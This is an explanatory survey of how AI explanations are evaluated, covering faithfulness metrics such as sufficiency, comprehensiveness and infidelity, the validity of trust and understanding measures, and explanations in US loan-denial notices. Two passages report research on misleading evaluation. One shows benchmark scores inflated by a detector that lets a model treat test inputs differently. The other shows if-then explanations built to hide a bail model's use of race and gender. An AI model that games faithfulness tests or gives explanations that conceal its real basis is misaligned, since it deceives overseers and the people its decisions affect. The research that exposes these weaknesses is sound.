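# Measuring the Quality of AI Explanations: Trustworthiness, Understandability, Relevance and the Limits of Comparison

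## What is measured when an AI explanation is evaluated

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning research that tries to show people why a model produced a given output. Many models in everyday use, from random forests to neural networks, combine their inputs in ways that nobody can follow by reading the model. An XAI method produces an explanation, which is something simpler for a person to look at, such as a list of the inputs that mattered most, a highlighted passage or a sentence.

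Researchers usually describe good AI explanations with words like trustworthy, understandable and relevant. Nobody can observe these qualities directly, so each study uses a questionnaire, a task or a computed score instead. People who use XAI methods often do not know how to evaluate the explanations they get. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed a small sample of 34 researchers and practitioners who had chosen to use such methods. Fifteen said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a difficulty in their work, and eight said they had either never evaluated whether their explanations matched the model or had simply assumed that they did.

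### One loan denial, three explanations

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old loan applicant who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her current account. A bank's model takes her age, income and balance as inputs and denies her the loan. The bank could explain the denial in several ways.

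It could send her feature scores, one number for each input. Two well-known methods compute such scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which takes the gap between the model's average prediction and its prediction for this applicant. It divides that gap among the inputs by averaging each one's contribution over every order in which they could be added. In an invented example where the average applicant gets an approval score of 0.60 and this one gets 0.35, SHAP might assign −0.22 to her balance, −0.05 to her income and +0.02 to her age, which add up to the gap of −0.25. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the applicant's data and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear model to these results, with the copies closest to her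 data counting most, and uses that model's weights as the scores.

The bank could instead send a counterfactual, which describes a similar case that the model would have decided differently. For example, it could tell the applicant, "With $14,000 in your account, you would have received the loan." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, partly because it doesn't require explaining how the model works internally.

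Or it could send a short text, such as "Your current account balance is too low." American lenders already write such notices. US law requires them to state the "principal reasons" for a denial, and the official interpretation adds that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

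All three explanations could be correct. The applicant learns from the feature scores that her balance counted most, but not how much more money she needs. The counterfactual gives her the amount but leaves out how much her age counted. The short text is the easiest to read and contains the least information.

### Trustworthiness, understandability and relevance

Trustworthiness covers two separate questions. The first is whether the explanation is true to the model, for example whether the low balance really drove the denial. Researchers call this faithfulness, or fidelity, and have many competing formulas for it. The second is whether the applicant trusts the explanation, which is an attitude she can report on a questionnaire. Trust is different from reliance, which is the behaviour of acting on the advice.

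A bank could send an applicant a fluent, reassuring paragraph that has nothing to do with its model, and the applicant might well believe it. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) warn in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* of people trusting systems that are not trustworthy. They cite a 1978 finding by the psychologist Ellen Langer that people are satisfied with "placebic" information, which has the grammatical form of an explanation but no content. A correct SHAP chart, on the other hand, could leave the applicant suspicious. A rise in reported trust is evidence about the applicant, and a researcher cannot tell from it alone whether the explanation deserved that trust.

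Understandability is how well the intended user can grasp the explanation and, through it, the model, which is harder. Günther's applicant understands the sentence about $14,000 but may still misunderstand the model. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also work, and that being two years older and better paid will not count against her. She may also think that similar applicants would get the same advice. A counterfactual guarantees none of this. It would still be correct if the model approved her at $14,000 and denied her at $15,000. Günther and colleagues illustrate the problem with a random forest, a common choice for this kind of data, whose decision boundary violates all of these assumptions.

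Relevance is how far an explanation bears on the recipient's question, goal or task. Wachter and colleagues write that a person might want an explanation to understand the decision, to contest it, or to learn what to change next time. The $14,000 counterfactual suits the last aim, provided she can save the money. If she suspects that the bank has misread her account, a list of the data it relied on would be more useful. An explanation that named her age would not help her change the outcome, even if it were perfectly faithful.

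The vocabulary in published work is much less consistent than this. In *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022) reviewed fifteen literature surveys, found the same criterion under many names, and sorted the criteria into eleven groups. One group includes trust, calibrated trust, appropriate trust and reliance; another includes satisfaction, comprehensibility and "explanation goodness". A reader who sees only the word "trust" in an abstract cannot tell whether the researchers recorded an attitude or an action.

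### From a quality to a score

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the social sciences' standard vocabulary for this problem into the study of computational systems. A construct is a quality that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can observe. An operationalization is the concrete procedure that turns the construct into a number, called the score. The paper's simplest example is socioeconomic status. A researcher who measures it by income will rank a wealthy artist with low earnings too low, because the assumption that income reflects status is false for that person.

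In the loan case, suppose the construct is the applicant's understanding of the bank's model. One researcher gives her the explanation, describes ten other applicants and asks what the model would decide for each. She gets seven right. This test assumes that a person who can predict the model understands it. Another researcher asks her to rate the statement "I understand why I was denied" from 1 to 5, and she answers 4. Both studies would report a result for "understanding", but the first score cannot be converted into the second.

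In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate two constructs in an experiment with 200 participants and a simulated AI that classifies time series. The first is the correctness of the explanation, which they set as the percentage of overlap between the highlighted stretch of data and the stretch that determined the classification. The second is the participant's understanding, which they measure by how many of the AI's decisions the participant predicts correctly and by self-ratings. Separating them lets the experiment test whether a correct explanation produces understanding in the person.

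A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results when the thing measured has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. If the loan applicant scores 7 on Monday and 3 on Thursday, having learned and forgotten nothing in between, the quiz is unreliable. A grading scheme is unreliable if two raters mark the same answer differently, and a questionnaire is unreliable if its items are all meant to reflect one attitude but do not correlate.

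Validity is the harder requirement. It concerns how well the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the intended construct. The time the applicant spends reading her letter is easy to record to the second, but a long time might mean careful thought or confusion. Three kinds of evidence matter most here:

- **Content validity**: the measure covers the whole construct. A quiz that varies only the account balance leaves out what the model does with income and age.
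- **Convergent validity**: the measure agrees with other, already validated measures of the same construct. Applicants who predict the model's decisions well should also do well when someone asks them what change would reverse a denial.
- **Discriminant validity**: the measure does not pick up other constructs by accident. If ratings of "I understand the explanation" mostly depend on whether the person got the loan, the item is measuring pleasure at the outcome.

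Agreement between measures is only limited evidence that they are valid. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, note that several indicators may agree because they share the same bias. For example, two questionnaires that an applicant fills in a minute after a denial could agree closely because both reflect her annoyance. Jacobs and Wallach also treat validity as a matter of degree, so a measure never becomes valid once and for all.

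### Why two measures of one quality disagree

Two auditors may check the same explanation for the same quality and reach opposite verdicts. Shanklin and colleagues adapt a distinction from the measurement literature to separate three possible sources of this disagreement.

The auditors may disagree about what faithfulness is, in which case more data will not settle the dispute. One might think an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation uses the factors the explanation names, while the other might think it is enough that removing those factors lowers the model's score.

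They may also share a concept but define it differently. Shanklin and colleagues construct an applicant for whom a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the model's risk score (in log-odds of default) by 4, but only when they occur together. A past delinquency adds 3 on its own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The lender may name two principal reasons. A SHAP-style rule splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so the notice lists the delinquency and the inquiries. A rule that ranks factors by how much correcting each one alone would lower the score picks the credit history and the credit use, since correcting either removes the full 4. The two notices share no reasons, yet both rules describe the model's behaviour accurately. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use incorrectly, the first notice would give her no reason to check it. The second rule misses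 factors when either of two is enough to trigger a penalty, because correcting only one changes nothing and the rule credits neither.

The last source is error in measuring the same thing. Two auditors might estimate the SHAP value for the account balance from different random samples, because the exact calculation takes a lot of computation, and get −0.22 and −0.19. Larger samples would bring their estimates closer together.

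When measures disagree, the right response depends on the cause. Sampling error calls for better estimation. If the measures specify the same concept differently, researchers should debate which version suits the use, and if they rest on different concepts, researchers should debate the concept itself. Shanklin and colleagues think most of the disagreement among faithfulness measures comes from differences in specification, at least for feature scores and selected input features, the only forms of explanation they examine. Trust and understanding are vaguer ideas, so measures of them probably rest on different concepts more often.

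### Three levels of evaluation

Evaluations also differ in who takes part. The usual division into three types comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing real tasks. For example, loan officers use explanations to look for mistaken denials, and researchers count how many they find. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend human-written explanations as the baseline. Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and simplified tasks. Participants might predict the model's decision, work out what change would alter it, or pick the better of two explanations. These proxy tasks are cheaper and easier to control, but less like real use. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people; software computes a score, such as the number of inputs an explanation mentions.

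This division is still in use. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) sets out the same three levels, and *XALIGN* (2026) uses them to classify its own study, in which domain experts interpret explanations on a real dataset, as "closest to" application-grounded. The qualification is fair, because interpreting explanations of real data is not quite the same as using them on the job.

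Doshi-Velez and Kim considered computed scores most appropriate for properties already validated in experiments with people, but also accepted them for immature methods and where such experiments would be unethical. In practice, few machine learning papers test explanations with people. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 56% of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11% included a user study. These figures are approximate, since the model agreed with the researchers on 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand. They also leave out human-computer interaction venues, where user studies are more common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes application-grounded tests of feature scores as rare and often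 the most useful for decisions.

### What counts as a context

Researchers often add that an explanation is good "in context", and the phrase needs an exact meaning before anyone can test it. Gilpin and colleagues break the requirements down into the role the explanation plays, the audience's knowledge and what the system is able to report about itself. Doshi-Velez and Kim add the time a user can spend. Ribeiro and colleagues remark that machine learning practitioners may be able to read a small Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilistic dependencies, where lay people would prefer a few weighted features. Six components cover these points:

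| Component | In the loan case | A change that makes a new context |
|---|---|---|
| User | Rejected applicant with no statistical training | The bank's credit analyst |
| Goal | Get the loan next time | Contest the denial |
| Task | Decide what to change, with weeks to think | Check a record in two minutes |
| Domain | Consumer credit | Medical diagnosis |
| Model | The bank's current model | A retrained version |
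| Presentation | A sentence in a letter | A bar chart on a screen |

"Within a given context" means that all six stay the same. Presentation is the easiest to overlook. Baer and colleagues observe that earlier studies compared XAI methods whose outputs also differed in appearance and complexity, so nobody could attribute the results to correctness alone. A researcher who compares a SHAP bar chart with a counterfactual sentence changes both the method and the presentation, and so has the same problem.

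Specifying the six components makes it possible to distinguish two problems. A score may change because the context has changed, for example when an analyst replaces the applicant or a chart replaces the letter. But two measures can also rank the same explanations differently for the same applicant, with the same goal, letter and model. The cause then lies in the measures' concepts, specifications or errors.

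## Faithfulness: whether the explanation is true to the model

Faithfulness is hard to measure, even though it does not depend on what any user believes, because researchers almost never have a correct explanation to compare with. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, call this the ground-truth problem. They also describe a trade-off: the most faithful explanation of a neural network would be a complete description of it, which nobody could take in, so any explanation a person can use leaves something out.

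Human judgement cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark by DeYoung, Jain and colleagues for models that highlight passages to explain their answers, separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is agreement with the passages that human annotators marked. A model may highlight a passage that any reader would have chosen and still have based its answer on something else. When people or language models rate explanations by how sensible they look, they are judging plausibility. To measure faithfulness, most researchers therefore alter the input and record how the model's output changes.

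### Three scores on one example

Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative and receives the review "superb, excellent, touching". Call the words A, B and C. A and B are near-synonyms. The model's probability for "positive" depends on which words it sees:

| Words in the review | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.90 |
| A and C, or B and C | 0.88 |
| A and B | 0.72 |
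| A alone, or B alone | 0.70 |
| C alone | 0.40 |

One XAI method highlights A as the reason for the verdict and another highlights C. *ERASER* offers two scores for deciding between them, both adapted from earlier work. Write x for the whole review, R for the highlighted words and s for the probability the model gives to its original answer:

- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R)
- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

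Sufficiency is the drop in probability when the model is given only the highlighted words. A small drop means those words are nearly enough for the verdict, so lower is better. A scores 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 and C scores 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, so A is the more faithful explanation.

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's predicted probability when only the highlighted words are removed. A larger drop is better because it means the model depended on those words. Removing A lowers the probability by only 0.02, because B still supports the same prediction, while removing C lowers it by 0.18. By this measure, C rather than A is the more faithful explanation.

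The calculations are correct. A is nearly enough by itself, but the model can do without it. C is far from enough by itself, but the model has no substitute for it.

The number of highlighted words matters too. If each method highlights two words, the pair A and C has better sufficiency than the pair A and B (0.02 against 0.18) but worse comprehensiveness (0.20 against 0.50). C's ranking has reversed on both scores. Many XAI methods give every word a number instead of selecting a few, so an evaluator who wants to use these scores has to decide how many of the top words to count as highlighted. *ERASER* uses the average length of the passages that people marked in the same dataset. It also has a version that averages the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words. The paper calls the best way to measure faithfulness "an open question" and does not claim that its scores are the best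 available.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a score for explanations that give every feature a number. They treat the numbers as predictions. If an explanation gives A 0.02, B 0.02 and C 0.18, it predicts that removing A and C together will lower the probability by 0.20. The evaluator makes many changes to the input, compares the predicted drop with the real one each time, squares the gap and takes the average:

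Infidelity = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the list of feature scores, I is the change, and φ·I is the sum of each feature's score times the amount that feature changed. In the review, a removed word counts as 1 and a word that stays counts as 0. E is the average over all the changes the evaluator might make. A lower value is better, and zero means every prediction was right.

The result depends heavily on which changes the evaluator makes. If she removes one word at a time, the real drops are 0.02 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.18 for C. The explanation with exactly those numbers has an infidelity of zero and ranks C first. If she removes two words at a time, the drops are 0.50 for A and B together and 0.20 for either of the other pairs. The only explanation that predicts all three of these drops correctly gives A and B 0.25 each and C −0.05, so C counts slightly against the verdict.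 On this two-word test, the first explanation has an infidelity of about 0.07, because it predicts a drop of 0.04 for removing A and B. The second would have scored about 0.05 on the one-word test.

Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the changes are tiny and affect one feature at a time, the explanation with the lowest infidelity is the gradient, which records how steeply the output responds to each feature. If the evaluator sets single features to zero, it is occlusion, which records the drop when each feature disappears. If the evaluator removes groups of features, weighted in a particular way, it is the Shapley value, the quantity that SHAP estimates. (In the review, the Shapley values of A and B are each 0.07 higher than that of C, whatever the model does with an empty text.) Yeh and colleagues count this as an advantage because one formula covers many methods and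 can generate new ones. But the choice of changes also largely determines which method scores best, so readers can learn very little from an infidelity score unless the changes are reported with it.

### One form for eight criteria

Shanklin and colleagues write these three scores and five others in a common form, which they call the faithfulness functional. It has three parts. The comparisons are the altered inputs that the evaluator compares with the original input. The assessment is the rule for what counts in the explanation's favour at each comparison. The aggregation combines the results into one number. They accept a rewritten score only if it ranks every pair of explanations as the original score does.

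| Criterion | Comparisons | What counts in favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Changes from a chosen distribution | Feature scores predict the change in output | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features, replaced by a baseline value | Summed feature scores track the drop in output | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features removed | Large drop | One comparison |
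| Area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) | Top-ranked features altered, in growing sets | Large drop | Mean |
| Prediction gap on important features | Noise added to top-ranked features | Large change in either direction | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only selected features kept | Small drop | One comparison |
| Insertion | Top-ranked features restored to a blurred image | High output | Mean |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Noise added to all other features | Small change in either direction | Mean |

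AOPC and the prediction gap on important features look almost the same in the table, but they differ when altering a top-ranked feature makes the model more confident. This counts against the explanation under AOPC but in its favour under the prediction gap, which measures only the size of the change.

Shanklin and colleagues also construct a model with four features and three explanations of one output. One explanation is the most faithful by infidelity, another by sufficiency and the third by comprehensiveness. The model's output never falls when a feature is added, and the calculation involves no sampling, so neither odd model behaviour nor sampling error explains the disagreement.

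### Incomplete specification or faulty measurement

Shanklin and colleagues use these reconstructions as evidence that the measures differ mainly in specification. They call faithfulness incompletely specified. Researchers agree that an explanation should make an accurate claim about the model's behaviour, but a highlighted word does not make a definite claim. It could mean that the verdict needs this word, or that this word is enough for the verdict. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second. A list of feature scores is just as ambiguous, since a reader can take it as a set of predictions, a ranking, or a way of selecting the top few features. The evaluator therefore has to specify which claim an explanation makes before measuring its accuracy.

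The probabilities in the table are exact, so better technique will not make the two criteria agree on the film review. If measurement error were causing the disagreement instead, the criteria should converge as researchers improve them.

The argument is weaker as a claim about the concept of faithfulness. The functional covers only criteria that judge an explanation by the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs. This excludes criteria that require an explanation to describe the model's internal computation, so the eight criteria share a standard partly because of how Shanklin and colleagues chose them. They do restrict their conclusion to this kind of measure.

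*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives an example showing that even the phrase "the model uses this feature" can be unclear. A target Y and a nuisance quantity X2 are independent of each other, and the model's inputs are X2 and X1 = Y − X2. The best model adds the two inputs, which cancels the nuisance and leaves Y. Suppose Y is 1 and X2 is 3, so that X1 is −2 and the model's output is 1. If an evaluator replaces X2 with 0 and leaves X1 alone, the output falls to −2, and X2 looks very important. But if X2 had really been 0, X1 would have been 1 and the output would still have been 1. A feature like X2, which improves predictions without carrying any information about the target, is called a suppressor variable. In the paper's medical version, a disease may depend on blood pressure and not on age, but blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good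 model corrects for age.

An explanation that gives age a high score is faithful to the formula inside the model, but a doctor would be wrong to read it as a sign that age is linked to the disease. Haufe and colleagues list SHAP, LIME, gradients and counterfactuals among the methods that give weight to suppressors. They argue that faithfulness to the model alone is not enough for most of the purposes people have in mind, such as finding out whether a model relies on a protected attribute. Even if this is a complaint about what people do with faithful explanations, the evaluator still has to decide whether "without X2" means the impossible combination of inputs or the realistic one, because the two give opposite answers.

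### What happens when evaluators remove features

Removing features creates inputs unlike anything in the model's training data, such as the impossible combination in that example, so measurement error is a serious explanation here. In the film review, C alone gets 0.40. "Touching" may be weak evidence for the model, or the model may respond oddly to one-word reviews because its training data contained hardly any. If the odd response accounts for part of the drop, the sufficiency score of 0.50 partly measures how the model responds to strange text.

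*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that *ERASER* scores can be raised artificially by adding a detector that tells ordinary texts from texts with words removed, so that the model can treat the test inputs differently. On a dataset of medical trial reports, the comprehensiveness of explanations drawn from the model's attention weights rose from 0.13 to 0.61, while the model's F1 score, a measure of its accuracy, stayed at 58.2. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.05 to 0.65, about four times the best result without the detector, which was 0.16, by LIME. The result shows that comprehensiveness can change greatly while the model's performance on real inputs stays the same, although an ordinary developer would not build such a detector.

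Removal can also take out too little. Yeh and colleagues point out that deleting scattered pixels from an image loses hardly any information, because the neighbouring pixels show much the same thing. They suggest removing whole squares instead.

Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, tried to find the least disruptive replacement by experiment. Their models read documents such as forms and receipts, using the words, their position and the page image. For each kind of input, they tried several replacements, substituting each for a random 10, 25, 40 or 80% of the features, and chose the one that lowered the model's performance least. For one model, this was a special mask token for words and the average image for pictures. They reasoned that every replacement removes information, so any extra drop in performance probably comes from the strangeness of the input. This is sensible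 but not conclusive, because a replacement that left some of the information in place would also cause only a small drop.

Shanklin and colleagues allow that the choice of replacement can raise either kind of problem they distinguish. If the evaluator knows what "without this feature" should mean, an unnatural input is a bad approximation to it, and better technique will help. If she does not know, she still has to specify what it means. Both problems can affect the same score, and solving one does not solve the other. The disagreement over A and C would remain even with a perfect method of removal, and settling what the highlight is meant to show would not make the 0.40 more trustworthy.

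### How far the measures agree in practice

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) were early to apply psychological testing methods to this question. They trained a network to sort small colour photographs into ten classes, and it reached 86% accuracy. They then explained its output on 10,000 test images with saliency maps, which give every pixel a score. Four maps came from XAI methods, including SHAP. A fifth came from an edge detector, which does not use the model and served as a control.

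They scored the maps with AOPC, altering up to 100 pixels per image. In one version they altered the map's highest-ranked pixels first, where a fast fall in the output is good, and in another the lowest-ranked first, where a slow fall is good. They also used a correlation score, which compares each pixel's value on the map with the drop in output when only that pixel is altered. They replaced altered pixels with either the dataset's average colour or a random colour.

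To test consistency, they treated each image as a rater that ranks the maps and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when all raters agree and 0 when they agree no more than random rankings would. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48 with the edge detector, whose rank varied less across images than those of the real methods, and 0.37 without it. For the correlation score, no value exceeded 0.18.

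A low alpha does not have to mean that the measure is faulty. An XAI method might really be more faithful on pictures of frogs than on pictures of trucks, and Tomsett and colleagues did find that scores varied with the class of the image. Their comparisons between measures are more informative here:

| Pair of measures | Rank correlation across images, lowest to highest of the five maps |
|---|---|
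| AOPC with average colour and AOPC with random colour | 0.57 to 0.77 |
| AOPC and the correlation score | 0.00 to 0.34 |

Both AOPC versions in the table start with the highest-ranked pixels. Changing the replacement colour, a detail of technique, reduced agreement somewhat and altered the order of the methods, but changing the criterion reduced agreement much more. This fits the view that specification accounts for most of the disagreement, at least for this network, although the correlation score is also noisier because it used only 100 randomly chosen pixels per image.

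The two directions of AOPC ranked the methods in opposite orders, and the edge detector was among the best when the lowest-ranked pixels were replaced first. Tomsett and colleagues attribute the edge detector's result to edge-like maps giving low scores to large areas of uniform colour. Painting over plain sky with the average colour removes little information that the model uses, so the output hardly falls and the map looks faithful. They stress that testing one model on one task shows only that such measures *can* be unreliable, and they advise researchers to repeat the checks on their own data.

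The DocXEval experiments are much larger, with 13 XAI methods, eight datasets and four models, and nine of their 17 metrics concern faithfulness. AOPC, sufficiency and three other faithfulness metrics correlated strongly with one another, and a sixth correlated with them at around 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and a metric called monotonicity correlated with none of the others. Saifullah and colleagues found that monotonicity, which can only be 0 or 1, was 0 nearly every time because a little noise was enough to make it so. Infidelity, in a version that adds random noise to the inputs, gave almost identical values to nearly all the methods. Both metrics failed as measurements in this setting because they could not distinguish between the explanations.

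There are two reasons not to read the strong correlations as refuting the older result. First, Saifullah and colleagues averaged each metric over a whole dataset before ranking the methods, while Tomsett and colleagues compared scores image by image. Metrics can agree about which method is better on average and still disagree about the explanation of a particular decision, which is what matters to a rejected loan applicant. Second, all the metrics that replace features used the same feature groupings and replacement values, as did the XAI methods. Occlusion, which did best on faithfulness, replaces features and records the drop in output, and AOPC tests it by doing the same. This overlap may explain some of the agreement between metrics and some of occlusion's success.

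The three methods that did best across all the criteria did not agree about the models either. On a collection of scanned business documents, raw attention, which takes importance from the model's attention weights, placed up to 80% of the most important features in the page image. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, placed most of them in the text. A user would therefore get a different account of the same model depending on which method they chose. Schuster and Boge argue that several methods can give the same wrong explanation, so agreement would not have shown that the explanations were right. They would count agreement as evidence only after each method had been shown to give consistent explanations in related cases.

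A third test measures the faithfulness of uncertainty attributions, a newer kind of explanation that shows which inputs make a model unsure of its prediction rather than which inputs led to it. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) used feature flipping, a method similar to AOPC. They replaced the highest-scoring features one after another and tracked how the model's uncertainty changed. They used 500 test cases each from a table of wine data with 11 features and from MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits.

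They then checked whether the scores of different XAI methods rose and fell together from one test case to the next. The average rank correlation was 0.821 on the wine data and 0.036 on the digits. The ranking of the methods was also more stable across test cases for wine (0.845) than for digits (0.261). Schiller and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lower consistency on the digits. The model's uncertainty was already low for most digits, so even a tiny change was large in relative terms. Replacing features can also produce an image unlike the training data, which raises the model's uncertainty, so removing one source of uncertainty may add another. The comparison does not isolate the effect of data type, because they replaced wine features with values resampled from the training data but blurred the digits' pixels, and they used a somewhat different set of XAI methods on each.

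Schiller and colleagues also included a check with a known answer, which is rare in this field. The theory behind their uncertainty attributions does not hold for methods that rely on random sampling, so LIME and a sampling version of SHAP should score badly. With one way of estimating uncertainty, those two scored about 1.21 and 1.22 on the wine data, where lower is better, and the three methods that satisfy the theory scored about 1.12. Feature flipping ranked the two groups correctly, but they consider the margin too small. The wine data was also where feature flipping had looked most reliable, so a measure that gives consistent results may still be poor at detecting a bad explanation.

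### Adverse action notices: choosing a measure for one use

If faithfulness is incompletely specified, a real use might supply what is missing. Shanklin and colleagues test this on the notices that American lenders must send when they deny credit, where the law is unusually detailed. Congress introduced the notice requirement in 1976 to make it harder for lenders to discriminate and to help applicants see where they fell short and correct errors in their records. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, confirmed that the duty to give accurate reasons applies fully to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025 along with much else, but the statute and the official interpretation of the rules still stand, and a 2026 change to the regulation did not affect the notices.

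The procedure they examine comes from industry. Vijayan Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo published it in 2022, and the bank later filed a patent application. It works in four steps:

1. Group related inputs into factors that a notice can name. Several measures of credit history, for instance, become one factor.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Divide the difference in risk score between the applicant and the reference among the factors, with the same averaging over orders that SHAP uses.
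4. Name the factors with the largest shares as the principal reasons.

The bank's procedure produces notices, but Shanklin and colleagues prove that it also contains a measure of faithfulness. To compute the measure, one replaces random groups of the applicant's factors with the reference's values and records, for each group, how much the risk score falls and what fraction of the factors named in the notice were in the group. The correlation between these two quantities ranks all notices of a given length exactly as the bank's procedure does. Once the measure is written this way, one can ask what justifies each part of it.

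A notice explains why the lender denied an application instead of approving it, so the reference profile should be someone the lender would approve. The purpose of helping applicants favours a reference just above the passing score. Nair and colleagues illustrated their procedure with a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every input, although they also discuss a reference on the boundary between approval and denial. If the lender approves people with five years of credit history and the reference has fifteen, an applicant with six years could receive a notice that gives her short history as a reason. One example in the official interpretation supports the closer reference by comparing the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Another uses the average of all applicants, so the argument for the closer reference rests more on the purpose of the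 notices than on the wording of the rules.

It remains unresolved how to treat joint effects. The bank's procedure splits them, like the SHAP-style rule that left credit history and credit use out of the applicant's notice. Splitting avoids counting the same effect in full for two factors, but that supports using it for notices only if a "principal reason" means a factor with a large share of the responsibility, and the rules do not say so. A lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice contains no shares. The rival rule, which ranks factors by the effect of correcting each one alone, better serves the purpose of correcting errors. But when either of two factors is enough for a penalty, this rule can miss both, because correcting only one leaves the penalty in place.

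Shanklin and colleagues examine only the comparisons in this measure and leave its assessment and aggregation for later work. They could justify only one of the two choices they studied, even with a statute, an official commentary and fifty years of practice to draw on. A lender who wants to rely on the bank's procedure would still have to argue that shares of responsibility are what the notice should tell an applicant, and explain how she could find an error in a factor the notice does not name.

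## Trust: what users report and when they rely on the AI

An explanation can score well on faithfulness and still mislead people about a model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (*How do I fool you?*, 2019) asked 47 law students which facts a model should use when it advises judges on bail. The students most wanted it to ignore race and gender and to consider earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two facts. They also wrote three explanations of the model, each a short set of if-then rules that imitates its verdicts. On defendants set aside for testing, each explanation matched the model's verdict at least 97% of the time.

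Next, 41 of the students saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations. They answered one yes-or-no question about whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Names race and gender | Names jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
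| Second explanation | No | No | 70% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

Each percentage comes from about ten students, so the difference between 70% and 88% means little. The jump from 9.1% to either figure is much harder to explain by chance. The students' written reasons also centred on race and gender.

The explanations could leave out race and still match the model because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race. Lakkaraju and Bastani construct an extreme case in which two features always have the same value. The model uses one and the explanation names the other, so the explanation matches the model on every input. Letting users ask for further explanations, such as how the model treats defendants of different races, helped somewhat. Of six other students who could do this, only one trusted the model.

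### Two attitudes and two kinds of behaviour

The bail question measured trust in the AI, which is a separate attitude from trust in the explanation. The students who saw the model's real rules presumably believed them and rejected the model for that reason. Reliance is a behaviour, and it is appropriate if a judge follows the model's correct recommendations and rejects its wrong ones. The experiment provides no evidence about reliance because no student decided a bail case.

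People's behaviour does not always reflect whether they trust someone. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) gives the example of a patient whose doctor proposes a treatment. She may trust the doctor but be unable to afford the treatment, or distrust the doctor but accept the treatment because she has no alternative.

### Asking people whether they trust the AI

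The easiest way to measure trust is to ask users one question, as Lakkaraju and Bastani did. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, describe a scale with only two questions, "Do you trust it?" and "Are you prepared to rely on it?" The second question is about intention, so even a truthful answer doesn't show whether users actually rely on the AI.

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) explain in *Perceived System Predictability* that a researcher who uses a single improvised question has no evidence that it is valid, though it may be. When several questions are meant to reflect the same attitude, the correlations between the answers show how strongly each question is tied to it, but a single question leaves nothing to correlate.

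Longer scales also have problems. The best known is a 12-item checklist that Jian and colleagues published in 2000 for automated systems in general. Most later trust scales derive from it and share many of its items, according to *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022). Two such scales may therefore agree because of the items they share. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) points out that researchers commonly used the checklist for AI even though nobody had thoroughly examined its quality for that use.

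Vereschak and colleagues surveyed 83 papers on trust in AI systems that advise human decision-makers. Only 22 defined trust, and they used 11 different definitions. All 11 treat trust as an attitude, and eight include a positive expectation about what the AI will do. Only three mention vulnerability, the possibility that the person will be worse off if the AI fails.

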